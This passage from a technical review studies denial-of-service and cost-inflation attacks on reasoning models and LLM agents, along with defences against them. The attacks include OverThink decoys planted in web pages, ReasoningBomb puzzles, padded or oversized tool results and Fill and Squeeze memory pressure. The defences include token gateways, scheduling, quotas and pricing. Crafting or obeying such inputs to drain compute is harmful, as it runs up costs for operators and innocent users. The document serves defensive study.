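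Zhang and colleagues combined the spending limit with limits on prompt length, sudden growth of the history and repeated calls. The combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks when they were replayed. Recorded attacks cannot adapt to a defence, so they also constructed seven sequences to stay below particular thresholds. The most expensive sequence cost 10.5 cents, exceeding the 10-cent limit because the software checked spending only after each call. This overshoot was small, but it can be as large as the cost of the most expensive single call.

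Tool developers have rarely added such controls. Of 3,830 public code repositories for MCP servers and connections, only 71 contained any recognisable form of these four safeguards, and none contained all four. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a tool server cannot enforce a spending limit, which belongs in the software that runs the agent and incurs the charges.

### Bounded Autonomy

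*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defence that combines several of these ideas. The agent decides how to do each part of a task, while a *host*, ordinary software under the operator's control, sets what the agent may work on and how many tokens it may use.

It starts with a fixed plan of subtasks. For a flight refund, these might be to identify the customer, check the ticket and issue the refund. The plan sets the order of the subtasks, the tools allowed for each and a test for whether each is complete. The agent can change its approach within a subtask, but it cannot add subtasks. The host checks the business's own records to decide whether a subtask is complete, and does not accept a tool's "completed" message or the agent's own claim as proof.

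When a subtask is complete, the host limits rereading by replacing the subtask's conversation with a short summary of the facts that later steps need. If the 20 calls in the earlier example formed four subtasks of five calls, and a summary added 1,000 tokens to the first prompt of each later subtask, the total input would fall from 400,000 to 115,000 tokens.

### One allowance per subtask

Each subtask receives a token allowance once. Retrying, replanning or restarting the agent does not earn it another. To choose the size, Chen and colleagues record normal runs and note the most demanding subtask in each task. They take a high value from this list, one that covers at least 95% of the tasks, and adjust it after checking it against tasks they had held back. If $\hat{Y}$ is the result and $q_1$ is the most that the subtask's first call could use, the allowance is

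$$B = \lceil 1.02 \times \max(\hat{Y},\, q_1) \rceil$$

For instance, if $\hat{Y}$ is 50,000 tokens and $q_1$ is 24,000, the subtask gets 51,000. The procedure resembles conformal methods for setting thresholds, but Chen and colleagues say it lacks the statistical guarantee those methods provide. Every subtask in a given field, such as airline bookings, uses the same $\hat{Y}$. An easy subtask therefore gets about as many tokens as a hard one, and an attacker who disrupts it can waste most of the tokens it doesn't need.

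A *gateway* enforces the allowance. All model and tool calls must pass through it, and the agent has no password or key for bypassing it. Before each model call, the gateway counts the tokens in the prompt, adds the maximum output and reserves the sum. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens and a maximum output of 16,000, it reserves 24,000. If the call then uses 9,500 in total, the gateway releases the other 14,500 and subtracts 9,500 from the allowance of 51,000, leaving 41,500. If the allowance is too small for the reservation, the gateway blocks the call.

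Reserving tokens before each call keeps the run within its overall budget, whatever the agent reads, provided the counts are right. Checking only after each call can let the run overshoot. But with reservation, the gateway may refuse a call that would have been short. With 20,000 tokens left, it would block the call in the example, which would have used fewer than half of them.

The gateway also limits how long a run can last and how many calls it can make. In the experiments, the limits were 35 minutes, 100 model calls and 400 tool calls. The gateway interrupts a subtask early if the agent keeps repeating a call or getting the same error without changing the business records.

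### Retries without a refill

An interrupted subtask may have failed for an innocent reason, such as a temporary network fault. But if every retry came with new tokens, an attacker could get more tokens by causing failures. Bounded Autonomy sets aside 10% of the total budget as a recovery pool before the run begins. All subtasks share this pool, which is never refilled, and the whole run gets at most three attempts. With a budget of 500,000 tokens, retries can therefore use at most 50,000 in total.

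To attempt a recovery, the host builds a new prompt from verified facts and leaves out suspicious tool results. It also checks what happened before the interruption, because the agent must not issue a refund again if the first one went through but its confirmation was lost. If the host can't tell whether an action took place, it doesn't let the agent repeat it blindly.

### Results under attack

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from a public benchmark, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. The comparison agent had the same task plan but none of the budgets or checks. Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of the tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, and their average token use differed by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the protected agent completed 86% and the comparison agent completed 83%.

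They then simulated three attacks at several strengths. This is the average token use with Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest strength of each:

| Attack | Without the controls | With the controls | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | – |
| Padding that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% |
| Repeated false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% |

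With the controls, no attack raised average use by more than about 20%. Only the large tool result made the unprotected agent use several times the normal amount, so it is the only severe test of the defence. The false timeouts added little use even without the controls, so there was little to reduce. DeepSeek's results were similar, with a reduction of about 74% for the large tool result.

The protection limited costs but did not always help the agent complete its tasks. Under the strongest padding attack, the protected agent completed 43% of the tasks and the unprotected one 57%. With false timeouts, the protected agent did better, completing 48% against 43%. With the large tool result, it was 3 percentage points behind. All of these attacks still partly succeeded as denial of service, because an agent that stays within its budget still fails if the customer gets no refund.

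With the recovery pool, the protected agent completed between 55 and 64% of the tasks, averaged over the strengths of each attack. When Chen and colleagues switched recovery off, it completed between 21 and 31%. A run-level budget that stops the agent at the first sign of trouble would be simpler but, judging by these figures, much easier to sabotage.

The attacks did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew the rules might try to use up the three recovery attempts, which could lower completion rates further. The token maximum would still hold, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

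### What the host has to know

The maximum holds only if the attacker can't alter the host or the gateway, every call passes through both, and the model provider enforces its output cap and counts tokens correctly. If the provider reports more tokens than the gateway reserved, as the GPT-5.6 users' records would have shown, the gateway stops the run but can't undo the charge.

The system also needs tasks that the operator understands well in advance. Someone has to write the plan and the completion tests, and the business must have records that the host can consult. Chen and colleagues worked out the allowances using between 23 and 210 training tasks for each of the four main fields. Customer service and routine office work fit these conditions because the same few kinds of request arrive thousands of times and a database records the outcome.

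Many tasks people want agents to do are less predictable. A coding agent looking for an unknown bug can't follow a complete plan written beforehand, and a research assistant's report has no database entry to show that it is finished. An operator could still use the gateway to enforce a total budget on these tasks, since that doesn't require a plan. But the budget would have to be large enough for the longest legitimate search, and an attacker could use that much too.

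## Shared servers: when one long request slows everyone else

A budget limits how much computation one request or one agent's task can use. But providers run many customers' requests on the same processors, so a request that stays within its budget can still delay other customers' requests. The delay depends on how the server divides its time and memory among requests and how busy it already is.

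### Batches, queues and memory

To generate a token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the calculation for a single request. Servers therefore group requests into a *batch* and generate the next token for all of them in the same round. Requests that don't fit in the batch wait in a queue.

In the simplest design, a batch runs until every request in it has finished. If 15 requests need 200 tokens each and a sixteenth needs 20,000, then 15 places stay empty for 19,800 rounds while other requests wait in the queue. Modern servers use *continuous batching*, which fills each place from the queue as soon as a request finishes. The long request then occupies one of the 16 places and leaves the other 15 available.

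Memory is harder to share. While a request runs, the server stores intermediate results for each of its tokens in the *KV cache*, and it normally frees the space only when the request ends. A processor with room for 180,000 tokens can hold 90 requests of 2,000 tokens each, but only five of 32,000. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) found that reasoning models fill much more of the cache than ordinary models of the same size, because they write more tokens. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a design that packs the cache more efficiently by storing it in small blocks, and handles two to four times as much traffic.

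Requests can take turns on a processor, but as *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) points out, a server can't safely commit more memory than it has. When the cache is full, the server has to keep new requests out of the batch or evict one that is already running. The popular serving program vLLM usually evicts the newest request, then later reprocesses its prompt and any output already generated. By default vLLM also takes the queue in order, so if the first request is too big for the free memory, smaller requests behind it have to wait.

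### When a factor of ten matters

In their survey, Gu and colleagues give a first estimate of how much one slow stage delays a whole system:

$$A_{\text{system}} = 1 + f(A - 1)$$

Here $f$ is the stage's normal share of the total time and $A$ is its amplification factor. Suppose a request normally takes 5 seconds, and text generation takes 60% of that. If an attack makes generation take ten times as long, the whole request takes $1 + 0.6 \times 9 = 6.4$ times as long, or 32 seconds. If generation normally took 5% of the time, the same attack would make the request take only 1.45 times as long, or 7.25 seconds.

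In an extreme case, SlowTrack, an attack on self-driving cars, slowed the software that tracks nearby objects by a factor of 454 on average, but the car's whole camera system by a factor of only 28. These averages fit the formula if tracking normally takes about 6% of the camera system's time.

Whether the delay matters depends on the deadline. A system that normally takes time $T$ misses a deadline $D$ only if

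$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

With $f = 0.6$, the 5-second request can meet a 60-second deadline even if generation takes up to 19 times as long, so it still finishes in time after the tenfold increase. With a 6-second deadline, generation can take only 1.33 times as long, so an attack that makes it take 1.5 times as long causes the request to miss the deadline.

A chatbot spends most of its time generating text, so $f$ is close to 1 and an attack that slows generation slows the whole request by almost the same factor. An agent that mostly waits for tests to run has a lower $f$. The formula assumes that stages run one after another and that nothing else changes, so it leaves out the time a request spends queuing behind others.

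### Queues near capacity

In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one server handles them one at a time. If a request takes $s$ seconds on average and the server is busy for a fraction $\rho$ of the time, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho}\, s$$

When $s$ is one second, the wait is 1 second on a server that is busy 50% of the time, 9 seconds at 90% and 99 seconds at 99%. A 10% increase in work therefore adds about 0.2 seconds to the wait on a server that is 50% busy and 90 seconds on one that is 90% busy.

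Language-model servers don't fit this model well. *Queuing for Inference* (2026) notes that their requests take an unpredictable amount of time, use more memory as they run, and are inefficient to interrupt. But more detailed models also show the steep rise near capacity.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) simulated this kind of slowdown for image classification. A small model on a device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker alters images so that the small model sends on nearly all of them instead of 46%, which roughly doubles the cloud work per attacked image. Without an attack, the cloud server ran at 63% of capacity, and the slowest 1% of normal requests took at least 165 milliseconds. That threshold rose to 834 milliseconds when the attack raised the load to 93%, and to 1,738 milliseconds at 100%. When the server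 started at about 38% of capacity, the same attack raised the threshold by a factor of only 1.6.

The harm also depends on what a system does with late results. In simulated driving, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A car that stopped safely when its camera system fell behind would be stranded rather than crash. The survey also describes an attack on a chain of several models. With the tested defences, the system either processed far less data or discarded 96.7% of it. A language-model application that automatically retries after a timeout may worsen the delay, because each retry adds to the load that caused it.

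### Two conflicting experiments

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked an 8-billion-parameter model running on four consumer graphics cards. They sent it ten prompts a minute, each intended to draw a very long response, with responses capped at 32,768 tokens. Memory use kept rising until the server ran out after the 80th prompt, and many requests failed or timed out. Lowering the cap to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. The server still slowed markedly at 256 tokens and remained stable only at 128.

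The results with low caps suggest that the server was very weak. Ten responses a minute of 256 tokens each come to about 43 tokens a second, which is less than a single user of GPT-5.6 was receiving in July 2026. Ten ordinary requests a minute might have slowed this server too. It also ran on the Transformers library, which is better suited to experiments than to serving many customers. A test on a server with eight data-centre processors provides stronger evidence. That server also collapsed after several tens of prompts, even with a filter that stopped repetitive output.

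Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found almost the opposite using vLLM, which has continuous batching. Even when 50 to 75% of requests were malicious and had very long outputs, other users waited only about 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token and received later tokens about 7% more slowly. *Late but Valuable* (2026) supports this with ordinary traffic. On one processor handling 56 requests, switching 42 background requests from fast answers to long reasoning slowed the monitored fast requests by an average of only 0.15 seconds. ReasoningBomb's traffic simulation could not show this benefit of batching because its server answered one request at a time.

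The picture changed once the memory was full. Wang and colleagues designed an attack called *Fill and Squeeze*, which fills the KV cache and then keeps it near its limit, so the server repeatedly evicts requests and redoes their work. They compared it with older attacks that took no account of the server's memory, including ExtendAttack. These are the average waits for a normal user's first token:

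| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain-text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s | 11.05 s |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s |

The paper calls attacks that only lengthen outputs "largely ineffective" against modern servers, but its table doesn't fully support this. ExtendAttack caused waits of more than ten seconds on two of the three models, and on the last one it did more harm than the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze. Long outputs did even more damage on SGLang, another serving program. With Gemma, an older attack raised the average wait to 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because SGLang reserves memory for up to 4,096 output tokens when it accepts a request, so its memory budget runs out sooner.

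The two papers therefore conflict less than they appear to. Long outputs do little harm to other customers until the server runs out of free memory, and then they do a great deal. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over eight processors instead of two and kept the attack's strength the same, the extra memory defeated the attack. During busy hours, normal users had already filled much of the cache, so the attack cost about 40% less. Hard caps help because they limit how much memory one request can hold.

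### Taking turns

A server can also interrupt long requests. On their larger server, Li and colleagues tested time slices of about 1,024 tokens. When a request had used its slice, the server saved the request's state and sent it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running against one attacker.

Li and colleagues found that time slicing made legitimate tasks with long answers much slower. A 20,000-token answer needs 20 turns, with a wait between each. The defence also remained weak against several attackers at once. If nine malicious requests take turns with one normal request, the normal one gets only a tenth of the server's time. Memory is still limited too, so the server has to keep a paused request's state, move it elsewhere or compute it again.

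*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) schedules by customer instead of by request. Each customer has a separate queue and a reputation score. After each round, the server compares each request's time, processor use, memory and length with those of normal requests, and lowers the scores of customers whose requests look abnormal. Customers with the highest scores go first, and those who have waited a long time regain points.

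The score also determines when the server starts trying to end a response. If $S$ is the customer's score and $S_0$ the score of a new customer, the threshold is

$$L = L_{\min} + \frac{S}{S_0}\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the server's maximum output and $L_{\min}$ is twice the average output. With an average of 500 tokens and a maximum of 8,000, a new customer's threshold is 8,000 tokens, and a customer whose score has halved gets 4,500. Beyond the threshold, the server makes the token that ends the output more likely, so the threshold is only a soft limit.

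In the attack test where it did best, PD3F completed normal users' requests at a rate nearly 500% higher than a first-come, first-served queue, and about 200% higher than a queue that rotated between users. Zhang and colleagues say that it preserves normal performance without an attack. This was roughly true for five of the six models, but Llama 70B completed requests at a rate about 40% lower than with the first-come, first-served queue.

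Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on ordinary language models against three known attacks. It depends on telling attacks from normal use, which is probably harder with reasoning models because their normal output varies so much. A mathematician who asks only hard questions might look like an attacker, and a real attacker could escape a low score by opening a new account.

### Quotas and the customers they turn away

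A quota limits how much each customer can use, without judging intent. In *GateDrain*, Gu and colleagues measured the burden this puts on legitimate users of the image classifier, using a defence called *Bounded Escalation*. Each customer can send an average of up to 0.69 images a second to the cloud, with short bursts of up to five. Logged-in customers go first, and anonymous requests can join only while the queue is less than half full. An optional global limit holds anonymous customers to a combined total of about 15 images a second.

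The attacker in the main test used 250 anonymous identities:

| Defence | Time exceeded by the slowest 1% of normal requests | Legitimate anonymous requests rejected | Estimated accuracy for all normal users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 0.8% | 89.7% |
| Customer quotas and priority | 1,600 ms | 2.8% | 89.5% |
| The same with a global limit | 85 ms | 52.1% | 85.5% |

Customer quotas did little to reduce the overall delay because each of the attacker's identities stayed within its allowance. Quotas work better when the attacker has fewer identities. Quotas alone cut the delay for logged-in customers from 1,736 to 252 milliseconds when the attack traffic came from 25 identities, but only to 1,730 when the same amount of traffic came from 250.

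An attacker can't get around the global limit by adding identities. The limit cut the delay from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it also rejected more than half of the legitimate anonymous requests. The 85 milliseconds covers only requests the cloud server accepted. Rejected users got the small model's answer instead, which lowered accuracy. Loosening the limit to 32 images a second reduced rejections to about 3%, but the delay rose to about 1.5 seconds.

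With or without the global limit, the server rejected only about 1.3% of logged-in customers' requests and finished 99% of the rest within 80 milliseconds, mostly because it gave those customers priority. Without the limit, however, anonymous customers waited longer, and the overall delay rose to 5.3 seconds. These figures come from a simulated server that handled one image at a time, so a language-model service would get different numbers, but it would probably face the same choice between protecting known customers and staying open to anonymous ones.

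A quota for language models also has to count memory, because limiting the number of requests doesn't limit how much memory they hold. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting each customer's share of the KV cache so that no single customer can fill it. They also suggest letting small requests pass a large one that is blocking the queue, although legitimate long requests might then wait indefinitely.

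Text that providers cache for later requests also takes up memory. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) describes a system that holds each group of customers responsible for the pressure it puts on this shared memory, but lets groups borrow idle space. The system does not try to stop an attacker who can create unlimited new groups. The attacker in the image experiment used a similar method, getting around customer quotas with 250 identities.

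## Which older repairs carry over: secret randomness, cheaper algorithms and charging the requester

Caps, budgets and quotas limit the damage a slow input can do, but the input is still slow to process. The most successful repairs for hash tables and regular expressions used a secret seed to keep attackers from knowing which inputs were slow, or used balanced trees and linear-time engines to ensure that no input was very slow. Crosby and Wallach also discussed making the sender of a request do some work first. Gu and colleagues call hash collisions and slow regular expressions the closest classical relatives of attacks on neural networks, so the same repairs might help reasoning models.

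### Sampling is not a secret seed

A secret seed protects a hash table because a set of keys that all collide under one seed will almost never all collide under another. Crosby and Wallach point out that the same idea works for trees. A *treap* gives each new item a random number and arranges the tree partly by those numbers, so items inserted in sorted order no longer form a long chain.

A language model also makes random choices, since it normally samples each token. Sampling would work like a secret seed only if a malicious prompt caused long reasoning on just a few runs. Liu and colleagues ran each ReasoningBomb puzzle three times on each model and took half the gap between the longest and shortest runs. This was only 12 to 14% of the average reasoning length, compared with 18% for competition maths problems. On Nemotron 3, where the shortest puzzles usually ran almost to the cap, it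 was about 1%. Rerunning a malicious prompt therefore changes the amount of reasoning it causes only modestly.

A secret would also be harder to keep in a reasoning model than in a hash table, because a single prompt can make the model reason for a long time and the sender can see how long the reply takes. To slow a hash table, an attacker needs thousands of colliding keys, and it is hard to tell from outside when two keys collide.

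An operator could add more randomness by having a second model reword each prompt. Paraphrasing weakened OverThink's decoys, probably by breaking up the puzzle, but it is much less useful when the puzzle is the user's whole question. If a user submits a Sudoku, the model still has to solve it after an accurate rewording, while an inaccurate rewording makes the model answer a different question. A hash seed doesn't have this problem because it never changes the result of a lookup.

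### Switching models

Since the strings that overwhelmed one version of Perl were harmless to the other, an operator might hope to get the same protection by picking a model at random for each request. Kumar and colleagues tested whether decoys carry over by optimising them for one model and trying them on two others. The table shows how many times the normal number of reasoning tokens each model wrote:

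| Decoy made for | Tried on o1 | Tried on o1-mini | Tried on DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| o1-mini | 2.9 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

The decoys averaged a factor of 15.1 on their own targets and 7.4 on the other models, so they lost about half of their effect, whereas the Perl strings lost almost all of theirs. The decoy figures are rough because each rests on only five questions, but the decoy made for o1 worked at least as well on DeepSeek-R1 as the one made for DeepSeek-R1.

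The length predictor used to train ReasoningBomb provides a second test. On new prompts, the correlation between predicted and actual lengths was 0.56 for both the predictor's own target model and another model, Qwen3-32B. Given two new puzzles, the predictor picked the one that would cause longer reasoning about 71% of the time on either model. Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.75 on the predictor's own target, but that figure is higher because it covers prompts the predictor had already seen in training, not because the predictor does worse on a different model.

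This was probably an easy test, because the original target appears to be an earlier Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained. The results on commercial models are more convincing, because the system that wrote the puzzles learned from the predictor's estimates rather than from those models' responses. Its shortest puzzles still made GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 4.5 to 8.7 times as many tokens as everyday reasoning questions did.

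Other attacks transfer less well between models. Liu and colleagues also tested Engorgio, which uses access to a model's internals to build gibberish prompts. Across the ten models, three sets of these prompts produced averages of 282 to 731 output tokens, fewer than the 1,158 for ordinary factual questions. Sponge examples built for one translation model likewise lost most of their effect on others. This is probably because gibberish exploits the quirks of one model, much as colliding keys exploit one hash function, whereas a Sudoku takes many steps for any model that solves it by trial and error.

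Even where models do differ, a random choice among a few of them gives little protection. Suppose that an input costs $H$ on a fraction $f$ of the possible choices. The average cost is then at least

$$f \times H$$

SipHash has $2^{128}$ possible seeds, and a given set of keys should collide badly under only a tiny fraction of them. With four models, $f$ is at least a quarter if one is vulnerable. Against ReasoningBomb, choosing at random among the four newer models compared earlier would have averaged about 23,000 tokens, nine times the average for GPT-5.5 alone. But zebra puzzles made GPT-5.5 write more than 23,000 tokens, so always using it would not have been safe either.

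Switching models also affects accuracy. In Kumar and colleagues' tests without decoys, o1 answered 91% of the FreshQA questions correctly and Mistral's model 60%. An operator who switched between them at random would give some users worse answers even when no one was attacking.

### A maximum far above normal use

The other successful repair was to lower the maximum amount of work. A language model already has a maximum even without an operator's cap, because the prompt and everything the model writes normally have to fit in its *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. Liu and colleagues write the number of generated tokens as

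$$L_{\text{gen}} = \min\{L_{\text{cap}},\; K - L_{\text{in}},\; L_{\text{stop}}\}$$

where $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the cap, $K$ is the size of the context window, $L_{\text{in}}$ is the length of the prompt and $L_{\text{stop}}$ is the length at which the model would stop by itself. With a window of 200,000 tokens and no cap, a 100-token prompt can draw at most 199,900 tokens. This is a genuine upper limit, but it is about 170 times the length of the average response to a factual question.

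By contrast, the slowest operation on a balanced tree takes only slightly more steps than a typical one. For reasoning models to match this, someone would have to find a way to reach the same answers in far fewer steps on every question.

### Fewer steps, fewer solvable problems

Theoretical results suggest that no such method exists for every question. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. As He, Fan and colleagues explain in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a longer prompt gives the model more to compute in parallel but adds no layers. To do more steps in sequence, the model has to write a token and then read it back.

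Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve with a given number of these steps. "Chain of thought" is another name for the written reasoning, and $n$ is the length of the input:

| Reasoning steps | Example for $n$ = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve |
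| Proportional to $\log n$ | About 10 | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to $n$ | 1,000 | Every pattern-matching problem that a basic regular expression can describe, and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | 1,000,000 for $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited by some power of $n$ |

One of their examples is deciding whether any route leads from one point to another on a map of one-way streets. If some widely believed conjectures about computation hold, no transformer of this kind can solve the problem for maps of every size without reasoning steps, or even with about $\log n$ of them. About $n^2$ steps are enough. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results on transformers without reasoning steps fit the first row.

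The results in the table come from a more general one. If $t$ is the number of reasoning steps, then

$$\text{TIME}(t) \;\subseteq\; \text{CoT}(t) \;\subseteq\; \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

The left half means that some transformer can use about $t$ reasoning steps to solve any problem that a simple theoretical computer, a Turing machine, solves in $t$ steps. The right half means that a Turing machine can solve anything a transformer solves with $t$ reasoning steps, and needs only about $t^2 + n^2$ steps to do so. (The wavy line means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors.)

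The right half sets a minimum number of reasoning steps. If a problem takes a Turing machine at least $n^6$ steps, then $t^2$ must be roughly $n^6$ or more, so a transformer needs at least about $n^3$ reasoning steps, however it was trained. The left half is weaker evidence about real models because it assumes a slightly idealised transformer and shows only that a suitable one exists, which doesn't mean training would find it.

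In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument to show that for any power of $n$, some problems need at least that much reasoning. A regex engine answers only one kind of question, so engineers could find a method that is fast for all inputs. Users can ask a reasoning model anything, including questions that have no short solution. Any fixed limit on reasoning therefore leaves some problems unsolved that a longer run could solve, whereas engineers can replace a regex engine without changing any answers.

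The theorems describe how the necessary reasoning grows with the input, not whether a particular 100-token question needs 500 reasoning tokens or 20,000. Experiments on simple tasks give a better idea of what happens in practice. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on three: deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros; whether a list contains two numbers that, added to its last number, give a multiple of a given number; and whether a route connects two points. They had proved that all three require reasoning at least proportional to the input's length in a simplified model where only a little earlier information can reach each new token.

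With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 soon did no better than guessing as the inputs got longer. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a similar minimum number of reasoning tokens for multiplying numbers and finding a median, using a different simplified transformer.

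### How much reasoning is redundant

Even when a problem needs long reasoning, a model may reason for longer than necessary. When Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to reason in exactly 200 words, it was almost always right on two of the three tasks, even for the largest problems they tested. Limits of 50 and 100 words were too short. They concluded that the model's own reasoning, which ran much longer, was significantly inefficient.

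Other researchers have tried cutting the reasoning short. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), full reasoning averaged 2,391 tokens per problem, and dropping the last quarter had almost no effect on accuracy. With only the first quarter, nearly half of the originally correct answers stayed correct. Some wrong answers also became right, presumably because the model had reached a correct answer and later replaced it with a wrong one.

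More recent methods choose a stopping point for each question. The method in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) ends the reasoning when new steps only revisit earlier conclusions. It saved an average of 26.2% of tokens across five models and five sets of problems, without reducing accuracy. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports saving 500 tokens on Qwen3-4B, a small model, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. On questions with numerical answers, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4%. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a small classifier reads the model's internal state to detect when the model has settled on an answer. This saved 39% of tokens but kept only 89% of the full accuracy.

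These savings are compatible with the theorems. When He and colleagues erased all the reasoning before the model answered, accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. When they kept only the beginning, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. A model seems to need the steps that lead to its answer but can often omit the steps after it.

Cutting redundant reasoning saves money but does little to stop an attack. Suppose a normal request uses 2,000 reasoning tokens and an attacked one uses 20,000. If early stopping removes 30% of both, they use 1,400 and 14,000, and the amplification factor is still 10. The factor falls only if attacked requests contain a larger share of redundant reasoning than normal ones. This may be true of questions with missing information, because models often identify what is missing early but keep reasoning.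 It is less likely for a valid Sudoku, because the model may not reach an answer until near the end.

Early stopping also does not cap the length of a model's reasoning. If the classifier in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* never detects a settled answer, as might happen with a difficult puzzle, the model writes its full reasoning.

The closest equivalent to a faster regex engine is a solving program like the one GPT-5.5 used on logic puzzles, but an operator can't provide one for every question strangers might ask.

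### Making the sender work

If operators can't reduce the work a request causes, they can try to make the sender do some work too. Crosby and Wallach discuss an attack in which a client makes a web server perform many RSA decryptions, a slow step in setting up a secure connection. One proposed defence was a *client puzzle*, a small problem that is much harder to solve than to check. The server sends the puzzle before starting the slow work. For example, the client might have to find a number whose hash value begins with 20 binary zeros. This takes about a million attempts, but the server can check the result with a single calculation. Solving one puzzle hardly delays an honest client, but an attacker who sends many requests has to solve one for each.

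Crosby and Wallach thought client puzzles could make sense for "fundamentally expensive operations like RSA decryption". They thought puzzles were inappropriate when an operation is slow only because the program uses a poor algorithm, since the programmer can replace the algorithm. By this standard, reasoning models are good candidates for client puzzles, because some of their long reasoning has no substitute that takes less computation.

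In practice, client puzzles would suit reasoning models badly. An RSA decryption takes a predictable amount of time, so the server can choose a suitable puzzle beforehand, but it can't know in advance how long a model will reason. A predictor like ReasoningBomb's would help only a little, because when it compares two puzzle prompts, it is wrong about which will make the model reason longer about three times in ten.

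The client puzzles would also have to take many hours to solve. At $30 per million output tokens, 20,000 tokens cost 60 cents. If an hour on one processor core costs 4 cents, a client would have to compute for 15 hours to spend as much.

### Charging by the token

Per-token pricing avoids both problems, since the provider bills the customer afterwards and charges money instead of requiring computation. A customer whose prompt triggers a lot of hidden reasoning pays for it, so such prompts are no longer cheap to send.

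Under a simple per-token price, the later tokens of a long response cost no more than the earlier ones, although they need more computation. The attacker also doesn't pay for the time other customers spend waiting. Sending ten of the 60-cent requests a minute would cost $360 an hour, which would deter most vandals but perhaps not a wealthy competitor or someone using a stolen account.

Per-token pricing fails altogether when the attacker is not the customer:

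| Who chooses the expensive text | Who pays for the extra tokens | Does a per-token price deter the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who pays by the token | The attacker | Yes, if the aim is to cause a financial loss |
| A subscriber on a flat fee | The model provider | No, because extra tokens cost the subscriber nothing |
| A visitor to a company's free chatbot | The company | No |
| The author of a web page or tool that the model reads | The company or its user | No, even if the user pays by the token |

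If a company pays for its model by the token, an OverThink decoy that adds 7,000 reasoning tokens costs it an extra 21 cents per request at $30 per million tokens. If 1,000 users ask questions that lead the application to the altered page, the company pays an extra $210. On o1-pro, which cost $600 per million output tokens according to Kumar and colleagues, the same requests would have cost an extra $4,200.

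The company could pass the charge on to its users, for example by selling them prepaid credits. This would discourage a visitor who types expensive questions, but the company would have to give up free access. It would not discourage the author of the page, because the charge would fall on an honest user who asked an ordinary question and couldn't see why the answer was so expensive. Client puzzles would have the same flaw, because the honest user's computer would have to solve them.
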